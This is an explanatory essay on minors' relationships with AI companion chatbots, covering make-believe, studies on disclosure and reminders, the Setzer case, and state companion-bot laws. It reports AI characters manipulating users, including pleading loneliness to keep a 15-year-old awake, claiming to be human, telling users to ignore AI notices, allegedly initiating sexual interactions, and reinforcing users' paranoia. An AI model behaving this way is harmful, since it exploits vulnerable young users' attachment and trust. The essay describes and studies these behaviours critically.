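A simpler explanation for long relationships with AI characters is that the users are knowingly playing. Mallory (2023) defends this view in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* by reinterpreting a story about ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist by repeating what people typed and asking questions. The secretary of ELIZA's inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him work on the program for months, but soon after she started using it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people.

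Mallory finds this implausible. If the secretary had believed the program was an intelligent being, she would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks it more likely that she was typing about private matters and didn't want a colleague to watch. Mallory admits that, unlike Weizenbaum, he was not there.

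Mallory describes the words on the screen as working like a doll in a child's game, prompting the user to imagine someone speaking to her. Sweeney similarly describes a social robot as a machine overlaid with a fictional character, which people invent with some help from the robot's movements and sounds. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, add that people imagine what artificial agents do when nobody is looking at them. A girl may be doing this when she pictures her AI boyfriend waiting for her after school.

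This kind of make-believe needs only one player who knows it is a game. Walton imagined cracks in a rock that happened to spell out a story about three bears, which people could enjoy although nobody had written it. If Mallory is right, a teenager who knows she is playing can play with a chatbot even though the software doesn't know it is a game.

Some adults describe their chatbot use as make-believe. Voinea and colleagues quote a woman who compared her relationship with a chatbot to reading romance novels. Another woman had set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She said she did not believe Leo was real, but that he had real effects on her life.

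Mallory argues that make-believe is a more plausible explanation than mass delusion, but these are not the only possibilities. A teenager may know that a chatbot is software and still sincerely believe that it understands her, as many of those in the Bangor study apparently did. Make-believe also doesn't rule out harm, since people can become dependent on a game. Friend and Goffin discuss critics' fears that users will become emotionally dependent on chatbots in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*.

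### Guilt toward a program

In *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, De Ruiter (2026) compared the make-believe view with what users say. She interviewed 11 adults twice each. Six used Replika and five used ChatGPT. Eight were in a romantic relationship with their AI companion, and three considered it a friend. She asked about feelings such as love, resentment and guilt, which people normally have toward someone whose good or ill will matters to them.

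Some answers fit make-believe well. When Tim's companion declared its love, he asked how it could know what love was, then told it that it was sweet. Sabrina excused her companion's forgetfulness because OpenAI had built it that way, but she didn't excuse her husband's.

Other answers are harder to explain as play. Chloe could replace a hurtful reply by pressing a button, but she could never bring herself to do it because she felt that she was speaking with someone. Lisa, a student in her twenties, felt guilty about ordering ChatGPT to summarise an article, because she wouldn't treat a friend that way. She first told de Ruiter that ChatGPT wouldn't feel bad, then that it "really won't feel that bad".

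De Ruiter concludes that users waver between treating a companion as an object and treating it as someone. She thinks make-believe explains some of this, but that a sense of obligation toward a fictional character would be out of place. But guilt can be part of a game too. A child may apologise to her teddy for leaving it in the rain, and someone playing a video game may feel bad about abandoning a loyal dog. Lisa's slip is better evidence, because she was explaining her beliefs to an interviewer who was not playing. De Ruiter also asked people directly whether they ever felt guilty, which may have encouraged them to say yes, and she recruited only people whose companions were important to them. Her interviews show that some adults waver, but not how many.

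Suppose Hannah, who is 15, has an exam in the morning. At midnight her AI boyfriend writes that it can't bear to be alone, and she stays up another hour. The table shows how each explanation would apply to her.

| Explanation | Why she stays | If a friend suddenly needed her | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic response | The plea makes her feel concern before she has thought about it | She would leave, with a pang | Fewer pleas from the character |
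| Make-believe | Comforting it is part of a story she enjoys | She would leave, as she would put down a novel | A good place to stop |
| Wavering belief | She sometimes thinks that it might suffer | She would hesitate and perhaps apologise to it | Talking about what happens when she closes the app |
| False belief | She thinks that it will suffer | She would feel torn between two friends in need | A clear explanation from someone she trusts |

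More than one explanation may apply at once. Hannah knows her boyfriend is software, but that doesn't rule out any of them, even false belief, because she may think software can suffer. A parent would learn more by asking what she thinks happens to it after she logs off.

### What teenagers say

Teenagers mostly describe their use of AI companions in practical terms. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, 46 percent said they saw AI companions mainly as tools or programs. The most common reasons for using them were entertainment (30 percent) and curiosity about the technology (28 percent). The third of teenagers often said to have relationships or friendships with AI companions also includes those who used them for role-play or to practise conversation, so the claim is misleading. Among users, 31 percent found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with their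 friends, but 80 percent spent more time with their friends than with AI companions.

Some teenagers use role-play as a way of writing. Megan Ice, another psychologist at the Child Mind Institute, has seen young people create AI characters and give them elaborate backstories. This resembles the work of the novelists who felt that their characters had wills of their own, except that the software writes some of the lines. Ice adds that teenagers can use a chatbot to try out identities they wouldn't feel safe expressing at school. A teenager who does this may be serious about the identity she is trying out even though she is only pretending about the character.

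Other teenagers want comfort. Ice says that teenagers often ask ChatGPT what to do about trouble with a friend, and that they call it "Chat" as if that were its name. The name is weak evidence that they treat it as a person, since adults also name their robot vacuum cleaners. A chatbot seems to attract anxious teenagers because it won't judge them and always answers.

The clearest accounts of relationships with AI characters come from teenagers who are unhappy about them. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour et al., 2025) analysed 318 posts from a Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the characters for emotional support or creative writing, then became so attached that it disrupted their friendships and daily routines. Some repeatedly tried to stop and went back, which a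 teenager may do even while knowing that the character is software. Those who stopped often did so after thinking about the harm, spending more time with people or getting annoyed with the platform's restrictions.

We can't tell from these accounts what the characters caused. Teenagers who are struggling have more reason to post about it, and lonely teenagers may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely. An experiment with 11- to 15-year-olds compared two styles of chatbot, but it tested immediate reactions, not attachments that grow over months. None of this work shows that teenagers respond to AI characters more strongly than adults do. Sanford quotes the psychiatrist Nina Vasan, who expects teenagers to be more vulnerable because the brain regions that govern impulses and emotions are still developing. That is plausible, but testing it directly would require teenagers and adults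 to use the same characters.

### Two cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI persona based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother's lawsuit against the company, as Sanford summarises it, alleged that he became increasingly preoccupied with the chatbot and that it initiated abusive and sexual interactions with him. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury ruled on her claims.

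Sewell seems to have known that he was talking to software. The New York Times reported in 2024 that he knew the replies came from a language model, and a notice above the chats said everything the characters said was made up. Yet he wrote in his journal that he was in love with the character. According to his mother's complaint, he also wrote that both of them got depressed when they were apart. He may have believed that the program had feelings, or he may have been writing as part of the story.

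The newspaper also reported that a therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. But the lawsuit alleged that his mental health declined after he started using Character.AI, so illness may have been a cause of his heavy use, a result of it, or both. Attachment best explains why he kept returning to the character, but it doesn't by itself explain his death, which may have had several causes whose relative importance outsiders can't judge.

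Whether he knew the character was fictional doesn't settle who was responsible either. Voinea and colleagues argue that a chatbot company can be morally responsible for foreseeable harm even to users who know a character is fictional. Unlike a novelist, who can't change a book in a reader's hands, a company can monitor conversations and alter its product.

In the other case, which did not involve a chatbot, two 12-year-old girls in Waukesha, Wisconsin, stabbed a classmate in May 2014. The classmate survived. The girls told police they had done it for Slender Man, a faceless figure invented on an internet forum in 2009. They had hoped to become his servants, feared he would harm their families, and had set out on foot for the forest where they thought he lived.

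The girls held a false belief and did serious harm by acting on it. But many children read the same stories without harming anyone, so the stories alone don't explain the attack. Doctors diagnosed one girl with schizophrenia, and psychologists testified that the other had come to share her friend's delusion. In 2017, both pleaded guilty to reduced or agreed charges, but because of mental illness, the court held neither criminally responsible. That was a legal finding rather than a psychological one, but illness is still the best explanation for the first girl's belief. The second girl's friendship probably mattered too, because the person she trusted kept telling her that Slender Man was real.

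### Who may lose the distinction itself

Psychiatrists call it a *folie à deux* when two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) warns that a chatbot could take the place of the second person. A user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more certain. The chatbot's next reply builds on what the user just said.

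To test part of this idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played users with different levels of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Each made the other more paranoid. This shows how a model can adapt to a suspicious user, but, as they acknowledge, no human took part. Two of them have also seen similar patterns in their own patients with emerging psychosis or mania, but they caution that such reports can't establish the cause. A person who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more because of the illness.

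People prone to psychosis probably face a greater risk. They tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, so they could give too much weight to a single reply that seems to confirm a suspicion. But believing that a chatbot is conscious may not be the main danger. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people changed their views on general knowledge questions more if they considered the chatbot intelligent, while considering it conscious was a poorer predictor. A teenager could therefore regard a character as a machine and still trust it too much when it agrees that his classmates are plotting against him.

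Severe isolation could add to the risk because lonely people are more inclined to attribute human qualities to gadgets and have fewer people to question a strange idea. But the evidence linking loneliness with heavy chatbot use comes mainly from adults, and it doesn't show that isolation makes teenagers mistake a character for a person.

The evidence that poor sleep can cause psychotic experiences is stronger, although it doesn't concern chatbots. Daniel Freeman and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 3,755 university students with insomnia to an online sleep treatment or to usual care. The treatment improved sleep and reduced paranoia and hallucinations. Most people who sleep badly do not become psychotic, and these students were older than Hannah. Still, a character that keeps a vulnerable teenager awake night after night could weaken his judgment when he relies on it most.

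Anderson considers teenagers most vulnerable if they are isolated, depressed or in the early stages of psychosis and spend long periods alone. He also warns that headlines about "AI psychosis", which is not a clinical diagnosis, can mislead parents. No published figures show how many adolescents have developed delusions while using a chatbot, or how many would have developed them anyway. A worried parent may learn more from what a teenager says about the character than from how much he loves it. A teenager who says "I know it's only code, but I'd miss her" is describing an attachment. If he says that the company is hiding that she is alive, and nothing could persuade him otherwise, he needs a clinician's help promptly.

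## What happens when the machine says what it is

Many teenagers who love an AI character already know that it is software, so telling them again may change little. A 7-year-old who believes that the dragon on her tablet misses her has more to learn from being told. Disclosure is any statement that the user is dealing with an AI and not a person, whether it is a notice on the screen, something the character says unprompted, or an answer to a question. Researchers have seldom tested how disclosure affects children, and most of the direct experiments used a small plastic robot and predate language models that could hold a conversation.

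### Fourteen interruptions

In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) introduced 144 children aged 8 and 9 at six Dutch primary schools to a humanoid robot called Nao. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, which chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a short fairy tale and danced. An assistant controlled the robot remotely, and it said the same things to every child.

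An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. With half the children, she explained what Nao lacked. For example, after Nao asked for a child's favourite colour, she said that robots have no favourite things because machines don't like or dislike anything. She also turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it carried on. The other children heard remarks of about the same length on topics such as football and fairy tales.

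The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 5. The last column shows how much of the variation in children's ratings the explanations account for.

| What children rated | Unrelated remarks | Explanations | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao can think, choose and have feelings | 3.53 | 1.60 | 69% |
| Nao is a kind of person, not a fake or a machine | 3.53 | 2.22 | 54% |
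| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 32% |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 | 26% |
| I can trust Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 | 8% |
| It felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 3% |
| Nao is my friend | 3.89 | 3.75 | 1% (not significant) |

The explanations changed what children believed about Nao far more than how they felt with it. The real change in beliefs may be smaller than the first row shows, because those questions closely matched what the experimenter had just said and some children may have been repeating it. Van Straten and colleagues included the second scale as a check, and scores on it also fell a good deal. But even the children who heard all 14 explanations placed Nao at only 6.0 on average on a nine-point line from human (1) to machine (9).

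Van Straten and colleagues point out that children of this age also feel close to animals, television characters and imaginary companions, so a friend need not be human or even alive. Trust is different, because a child who has just learned that people put all of Nao's words into a computer has a reason to doubt that it can keep a secret, and one of the trust questions was about keeping secrets. The children may also have felt that Nao was hiding something, since it never mentioned its limits.

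Earlier researchers had told children how a robot worked, or let them watch someone program it, with little effect on how they saw it. Van Straten and colleagues think this was because those explanations covered the robot's machinery but not its supposed thoughts and feelings. If that holds for AI characters, just saying "I am an AI" will leave many of a child's beliefs unchanged.

### When the robot describes itself

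In that experiment an adult explained Nao's limits, partly because children would find her more credible than the robot. A robot that discusses its own limits also sounds self-aware, which undermines the message. But children using AI characters usually have no adult with them, so it matters what happens when the machine describes itself.

The Amsterdam researchers tried this twice. In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged 7 to 10 met Nao once. It described itself to only some of them, and some also knew that a person was controlling it. Children who heard the self-description saw Nao as less similar to themselves, but it changed nothing else that the researchers measured, including closeness and trust. Knowing about the controller had more effect, making Nao seem less independent and less humanlike.

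*Transparent robots* (2023) reports a different result in a study of 276 children aged 8 to 10. The robot Nao told some of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological abilities. These children felt less close to Nao and trusted it less than the other children did. Both differences were associated with a weaker tendency to see Nao as humanlike.

So closeness fell in only one of the three experiments, and trust in two. The children's ages hardly differed, so age is unlikely to explain this. What Nao said probably matters more. A later paper, *On sharing and caring* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2022), says the self-description that had so little effect gave factual information about the robot. A robot can give facts about itself, such as its height, without denying that it has feelings, whereas in the 2023 experiment Nao told children what it lacked.

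It may also matter who tells a child that an AI character feels nothing. The child might dismiss this from an adult but find it harder to ignore from the character itself. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared the two directly.

Sample size alone could explain part of the difference. In the 2020 experiment, closeness was 0.14 points lower among children who heard the explanations. With 72 children in each group, the true effect could have been anything from a slight rise to a fall of almost 0.4 points, which is nearly as large as the fall in trust. The experiment therefore didn't show that disclosure leaves closeness unchanged. The 2023 experiment had almost twice as many children, so it was better able to detect a modest fall.

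Before that result, van Straten had concluded from the first two experiments that children may see robots as potential friends whatever they know about the technology. She told the University of Amsterdam (2021) that it may therefore be possible to have the benefits of such friendships without deceiving anyone. The later experiment suggests that honesty can make children feel less close to a robot, though they may still call it a friend. Parents who worry about attachment to AI characters might welcome the reduced closeness.

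Admitting a limitation can also make a machine more appealing. Van Straten and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which children became more eager to befriend robots with poor hearing after a robot told them it could not hear well. In another, high-school students felt closer to a robot that spoke of worry and loneliness than to one that gave only facts. Van Straten's own team in Amsterdam studied 293 children aged 7 to 10 at a science museum and found that they were no more inclined to see the robot Nao as a friend when it confided in them. But an AI boyfriend might tell a 15-year-old, "I'm only code, and it hurts that I can't hold your hand", which discloses what it is while also asking for sympathy.

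Some of the explanations used in the robot experiments also no longer fit current chatbots. To show the children how limited Nao was, the experimenter invited them to answer one of its questions with "pizza". Nao could not respond properly because its computer held only sentences about fries and pancakes, but a language model could. The experimenter also told children that they couldn't really talk to Nao, which would be a strange thing to say about a chatbot in 2026. Anyone repeating the experiment with an AI character will need explanations that are still true, and these are harder to demonstrate.

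### Two chatbots and a group project

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) used conversations more like those with today's chatbots. The researchers recruited 284 parent-child pairs online in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. The researchers generated both conversations with GPT-4.5 and matched them in length and in the support the chatbot offered. In both, the chatbot encouraged the student to speak to the group.

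The "relational" chatbot said that it hated what had happened, cared, was always there to listen, and was proud of the student. The "transparent" one said that AI does not experience feelings but knows that being ignored can upset students. It then talked about what many students feel and what research shows.

Of the 253 adolescents who expressed a view, 66.8 percent preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8 percent preferred the transparent one, and 19.4 percent thought them equally good. Including the 27 adolescents who wanted to chat with neither and the 4 who were unsure lowers the shares to about 60 percent for the relational chatbot and 12 percent for the transparent one. Parents were more cautious, but 53.4 percent of those with a view still preferred the relational chatbot for their child, and 28.8 percent preferred the transparent one.

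The table gives the adolescents' average ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Relational chatbot | Transparent chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Adolescents probably found the transparent chatbot somewhat less helpful than the other one, although Kim and colleagues conclude that they found the two about equally helpful, and that transparency therefore lowers perceived humanness without making a chatbot seem less useful. The difference in helpfulness was not significant in their test, which adjusted for characteristics such as age, but it was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant. With this many participants, a plain comparison of the two average helpfulness ratings would show a difference well beyond chance.

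Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot tended to have worse family relationships, as rated by their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one (46.6 versus 51.9, on a scale where 50 is average). They also reported more anxiety (51.3 versus 44.9) and more stress. A single survey can't show whether unhappy children seek out warm chatbots or something else explains both. Still, the adolescents most drawn to a chatbot that claims to care may be those with the least support from other people.

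Two limits matter more than the sample. The adolescents read conversations instead of holding them, so when they rated emotional closeness they were judging a chatbot's reply to someone else about a bad day. They also spent only a quarter of an hour with two transcripts, which can capture a first impression but not attachment. A first impression could mislead, as a four-week experiment by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) shows. People in that experiment used AI models that the researchers had steered to varying degrees towards seeking a relationship. The relationship-seeking models were appealing at first but became less enjoyable, while signs of attachment grew.

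The other limit is that the two chatbots differed in tone as well as in what they disclosed. In the transparent conversation, the chatbot mentions what AI lacks in only one line. The rest of what it says is impersonal, with no "I" and frequent references to "many students". One student says that the day was awful and thanks the chatbot, while the other says only that the day wasn't good. Both conversations, as printed, also label the chatbot's lines "AI", so neither chatbot hid that it was a machine. The lower ratings may therefore reflect dislike of the transparent chatbot's impersonal tone.

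An experiment could separate the effects of warmth and disclosure by adding a warm chatbot that says it is an AI and an impersonal one that does not. Designers most need to know about the warm chatbot that discloses. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends warm and honest replies, an easy way to end the conversation, and no hint that the AI has needs the user must meet. Some of the chatbots that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed already introduced themselves to children as "your AI friend", which tells children truthfully that the chatbot is an AI but also that it is their friend.

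### Should a chatbot keep reminding people?

Kim and colleagues propose that chatbots for young people should state their limits and repeat the reminder over time. New York already requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours. The robot research gives some support for repetition. Fourteen explanations in 12 minutes changed children's beliefs a great deal, though nobody knows whether two or three would have worked as well. A reminder also gives a child who has forgotten an earlier notice another chance to connect it with the character's stories.

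Reminders might also help users judge how far to rely on a chatbot. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) summarises research finding that transparency about how a talking machine works can help children judge how much to trust it. In one of the studies it summarises, children's trust shifted most when they learned where the machine got its information. This suggests that a reminder could help more by explaining why an answer may be wrong than by repeating that no human is typing.

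Some evidence also links seeing a chatbot as human with its influence on users' lives. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that using a companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days. But participants who saw more humanity in the chatbot reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends. The researchers didn't assign people to see the chatbot as human, and those who did also wanted social connection more, so making it seem less human might not have reduced its influence.

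The main case against mandatory reminders comes from Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology. In February 2026 they published an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, titled *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* according to The Independent. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasoning. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots learn nothing new from a reminder, because they already know they are not talking to a human and become attached anyway.

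Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminders could strengthen attachment. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them, tease them or turn the whole school against them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer. On this view, reminding a lonely teenager that the chatbot isn't human could encourage them to say more and so grow more attached.

Campos-Castillo and Laestadius are most concerned that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could distress them. Some users who take comfort from a chatbot are sad that it is artificial, and a reminder may bring that sadness back when they are already low. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo warns that an isolated person who hears that their only companion is out of reach could become more likely to think of suicide. She and Laestadius mention one young person's final message before their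 death, about wanting to join the chatbot. They don't say that a reminder played any part in the death, and one message can't show that it did. They want researchers to study how to word reminders and when to pause them.

Their first point is well supported for the people it describes. Users in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) knew their conversations were artificial and still found them emotionally important, as did many of the adults and teenagers who have described their AI companions to researchers. But reminders may affect how strong an attachment becomes. In the 2023 robot experiment, children who heard Nao's admissions still played with it but felt less close to it. The point also doesn't apply to users who don't know they are talking to an AI, such as a 12-year-old who thinks a woman named Charlotte is answering.

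The evidence for the claim about confiding is more mixed. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* reports that many Character.AI fans saw the absence of other people as part of the appeal. But PsyPost describes an experiment in which people revealed less about themselves to a chatbot presented as a bot called D12 than to one introduced as a human. Both findings may be right, since people who choose a companion app have already decided that they like talking to software, while participants in an experiment may not have. If so, a reminder could make a newcomer more guarded without having that effect on a devoted user.

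No trial published in 2026 or earlier appears to have given some young users reminders that they are talking to an AI, given others none, and then compared their beliefs, attachment and mood. So the predicted benefits and harms for teenagers are both inferences from other research.

The two sides are also partly talking about different users. Reminders are potentially most useful to young children and anyone who believes the character is real, while the fear of causing distress concerns isolated people who know the truth and would rather not dwell on it. Reminders on a timer appear regardless of who the user is or what is being discussed, so one may interrupt a quiz about dinosaurs or a boy admitting that he has no friends. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect a reminder to do less harm during the quiz, and a model could in principle hold it back during the admission. But if the model waits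 for a calm moment, a user who is always upset may never get the reminder, and the operator would be relying on the model to recognise distress correctly.

### A notice, an admission and an answer

Children encounter different forms of disclosure in very different ways, although people who argue about disclosure often treat the forms as interchangeable. The app displays a notice, or banner, which stays on the screen whatever the character says and doesn't interrupt the story. But a 4-year-old can't read it, a talking toy may have nowhere to show it, and a teenager may stop noticing it after the first week. None of the experiments with children or adolescents described here tested a banner. *CompanionSim* (2026) cites evaluations in which standard disclaimers often had little effect in real use. That fits the case of Sewell Setzer, whose chats carried such a disclaimer.

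A notice can also contradict the character. If the line at the top of the window reads "This is not a real person" and the character says "Ignore that, I'm real", a child who has been talking to the character for weeks has to decide which to believe. Experiments on children's trust in speakers suggest that she might favour whichever source has been right before, but none of them tested a friend's word against a written notice.

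Researchers know more about what happens when a character says, without being asked, that it is a machine. Two of the Amsterdam experiments tested this with a robot and got conflicting results, and Kim and colleagues tested something similar on paper. A child who can't read can still hear such an admission. Because it comes from the character that might otherwise claim to be real, she doesn't have to choose between conflicting accounts. But the admission interrupts the game, and it can become the kind of confiding that draws people closer.

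The third form is a truthful answer to a sincere question. A child gets this answer when she wants to know, but only if she asks. Gausen and colleagues measured how often models give such an answer, but not how it affects the person who hears it. No experiment described here tested that effect in children. In the 2020 robot study, the experimenter asked children to save their questions and responded to any they asked anyway with replies such as "Shall we talk about that later?" The student in Kim and colleagues' conversations never asks what the chatbot is.

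A fourth disclosure changed children's beliefs most clearly. An adult sat beside the child, explained what the robot could not do and then showed her. Parents can do much the same with an AI character, for instance by starting a new chat and letting a child see that the character can no longer give her name. This would work only if the app had saved nothing about her.

Answering a sincere question avoids one of the problems with scheduled reminders, because the user chooses the moment, but the answer can still cause distress. A lonely 14-year-old who types "are you real?" may want the truth and also hope that the answer is yes. The reply has to be true, but nobody has yet tested whether teenagers take it better when the character adds that it can keep talking, suggests someone they could call, or says nothing more.

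## What laws and developers require of chatbots talking to minors

From January 2027, a chatbot that tells a 14-year-old in New York that it is human could cost its operator up to $25,000. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve American states with laws on companion chatbots. All twelve require some notice that the user is dealing with an AI. Newer laws also restrict what the character itself may say, which raises the question of whether they forbid fiction as well as lies.

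### New York and the word "fictional"

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve kinds of feature that operators may not offer to anyone under 18. The first is producing output that suggests the chatbot is a "real or fictional individual or character" that is human, is alive or has human emotions. Others include implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, giving personal opinions, and deceiving minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature".

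A 9-year-old might type "you're a dragon and I'm a knight", and the chatbot might reply, "I have been lonely in this cave for a hundred years." Read literally, the law covers this reply, because it suggests that the chatbot is a fictional character that is alive and lonely. The law makes no exception for a child who started the game and knows it is pretend.

"Fictional individual" could be read more narrowly, as an invented person whom a chatbot passes off as real, such as Charlotte, the supposed woman behind the helpline. But a separate clause already covers outputs that tend to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones, so the first clause would add little if it also required deception. New York's law also has no exemption for video game characters, unlike California's and Washington's.

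The first draft, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have banned outputs suggesting that the chatbot was any real or fictional character, even a robot with no feelings. It would also have banned chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". Legislators dropped the pronoun ban and limited the rule on characters to those that are human, alive or emotional, but they kept the word "fictional". They made the rule on flattery stricter by removing the condition that it applied only when a chatbot put flattery above the user's safety.

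A chatbot could probably still tell a child a story, because a line like "The dragon was lonely" doesn't suggest that the chatbot is the dragon. A developer might have the model narrate and let the child decide what the knight does, though she would lose the chance to talk to the dragon.

The law also bars a chatbot from using "matters personal to the user" that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. This could stop a character from bringing up on Thursday what a girl said on Monday while pretending to be a runaway.

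Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no regulation or court decision that interprets the New York law. The attorney general, who enforces it, can issue rules and may clarify how it applies to fiction.

### California and the meaning of a claim

California enacted SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators that let children use a companion chatbot to take "reasonable measures" to stop it from claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". The June version, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), did not mention emotion. The addition matters because AI characters often express emotion, such as by saying they missed someone, but rarely say they are conscious.

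Whether the dragon's line breaks this rule depends on what counts as a claim. In ordinary English, to claim something is to put it forward as true, so an actor who says "I am Hamlet the Dane" isn't claiming to be a prince. The law also bars chatbots from "expressing or simulating romantic interest" in a child, which supports this reading because legislators evidently mentioned pretence when they meant to cover it. On this reading, a lonely dragon does not break the law, but an AI boyfriend does, even if both sides treat the romance as a game.

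A cautious operator may still block the dragon character, because the law contains no general exemption for fiction and a company can't always tell whether a child takes a line as part of a story. "I missed you" is especially risky because it reads the same inside a story as outside one. But if a child stops playing and sincerely asks whether she is talking to a human, a false answer is a claim to be human under any interpretation.

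Under the "reasonable measures" standard, one false answer does not necessarily break the law if the operator took sensible precautions. But adding a line to the system prompt would probably not be enough on a platform where users write their own characters. Gausen and colleagues found that a contrary instruction usually overrides such a line.

Operators in California must also notify children that they are dealing with an AI, repeat the notice during long conversations, and put it in language and a format suited to a child. A written banner would be unlikely to meet that standard for a 4-year-old. The law sets no interval for the notices, although it replaces an earlier rule that required one every three hours for known minors. By default, operators must turn off memory of past conversations and limit each session to an hour, and only a parent can change these settings. By 1 January 2028,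 and every two years after that, operators must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

### Washington and the other states

Washington's House Bill 2225 protects adults as well as minors. The governor signed it on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from claiming to be human to anyone, "including when asked". Operators must also prevent any output that conflicts with the notice that the chatbot is artificial, so a character could not tell a user to ignore the notice.

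Tobey and colleagues say Washington's rule goes furthest, because in several other states the ban on chatbots claiming to be human applies only when the user is a minor. An earlier draft, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, would have made the duty absolute. For adults, California requires only a notice that the chatbot is AI, and only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Washington requires the notice in every case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Operators there must repeat it every three hours, or every hour for minors.

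Washington's ban covers claims to be human but not claims to have feelings, so a chatbot playing a dragon may say that it is lonely. But operators must stop chatbots from using certain techniques on minors, including imitating a romantic partner and simulating loneliness or guilt when a user wants to end the conversation. If Hannah had said goodnight before her AI boyfriend wrote that it couldn't bear to be alone, that message would count as both techniques.

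The table applies the three laws to lines that a 13-year-old might read. No court has ruled on any of these examples.

| What the chatbot writes | New York | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm a real woman," in answer to a sincere question | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "I love you," as an AI boyfriend | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "I missed you," as a friend | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed, unless it prompts her to come back |
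| "I'm lonely in my cave," as a dragon in a game | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| "The dragon was lonely," as a storyteller | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Several states also bar chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this to other licensed professions, such as dietitians and attorneys. These rules are aimed at characters like the Autism Therapist that told "Emma" about its years of training. Connecticut prohibits operators from offering a companion chatbot to minors if they can reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

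The laws also differ in who can sue. In New York, only the attorney general can, although the first draft would have let injured users sue as well. California allows public prosecutors to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress. In Washington, individual consumers can sue under the state's consumer protection law (Mayer Brown, 2026).

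### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, resembles California's rule for adults. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Act set this duty to begin in August 2026. Under its preamble, providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of their age if the system is also meant for them. The Act separately bans AI that exploits such vulnerability to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It does not list things that a character may not say about itself.

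China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft required operators to tell users they were talking to an AI, to remind them of this if they showed signs of dependence, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Minors would have needed a guardian's consent to use services offering emotional companionship. The draft relied more on controlling access than the American laws do.

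### What the companies require

Some developers had rules about minors before the newest laws. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under these principles, models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and avoid immersive romantic role-play with them, even if it isn't explicit and the user calls it fiction. Like California, OpenAI therefore treats pretend romance more strictly than other kinds of pretending.

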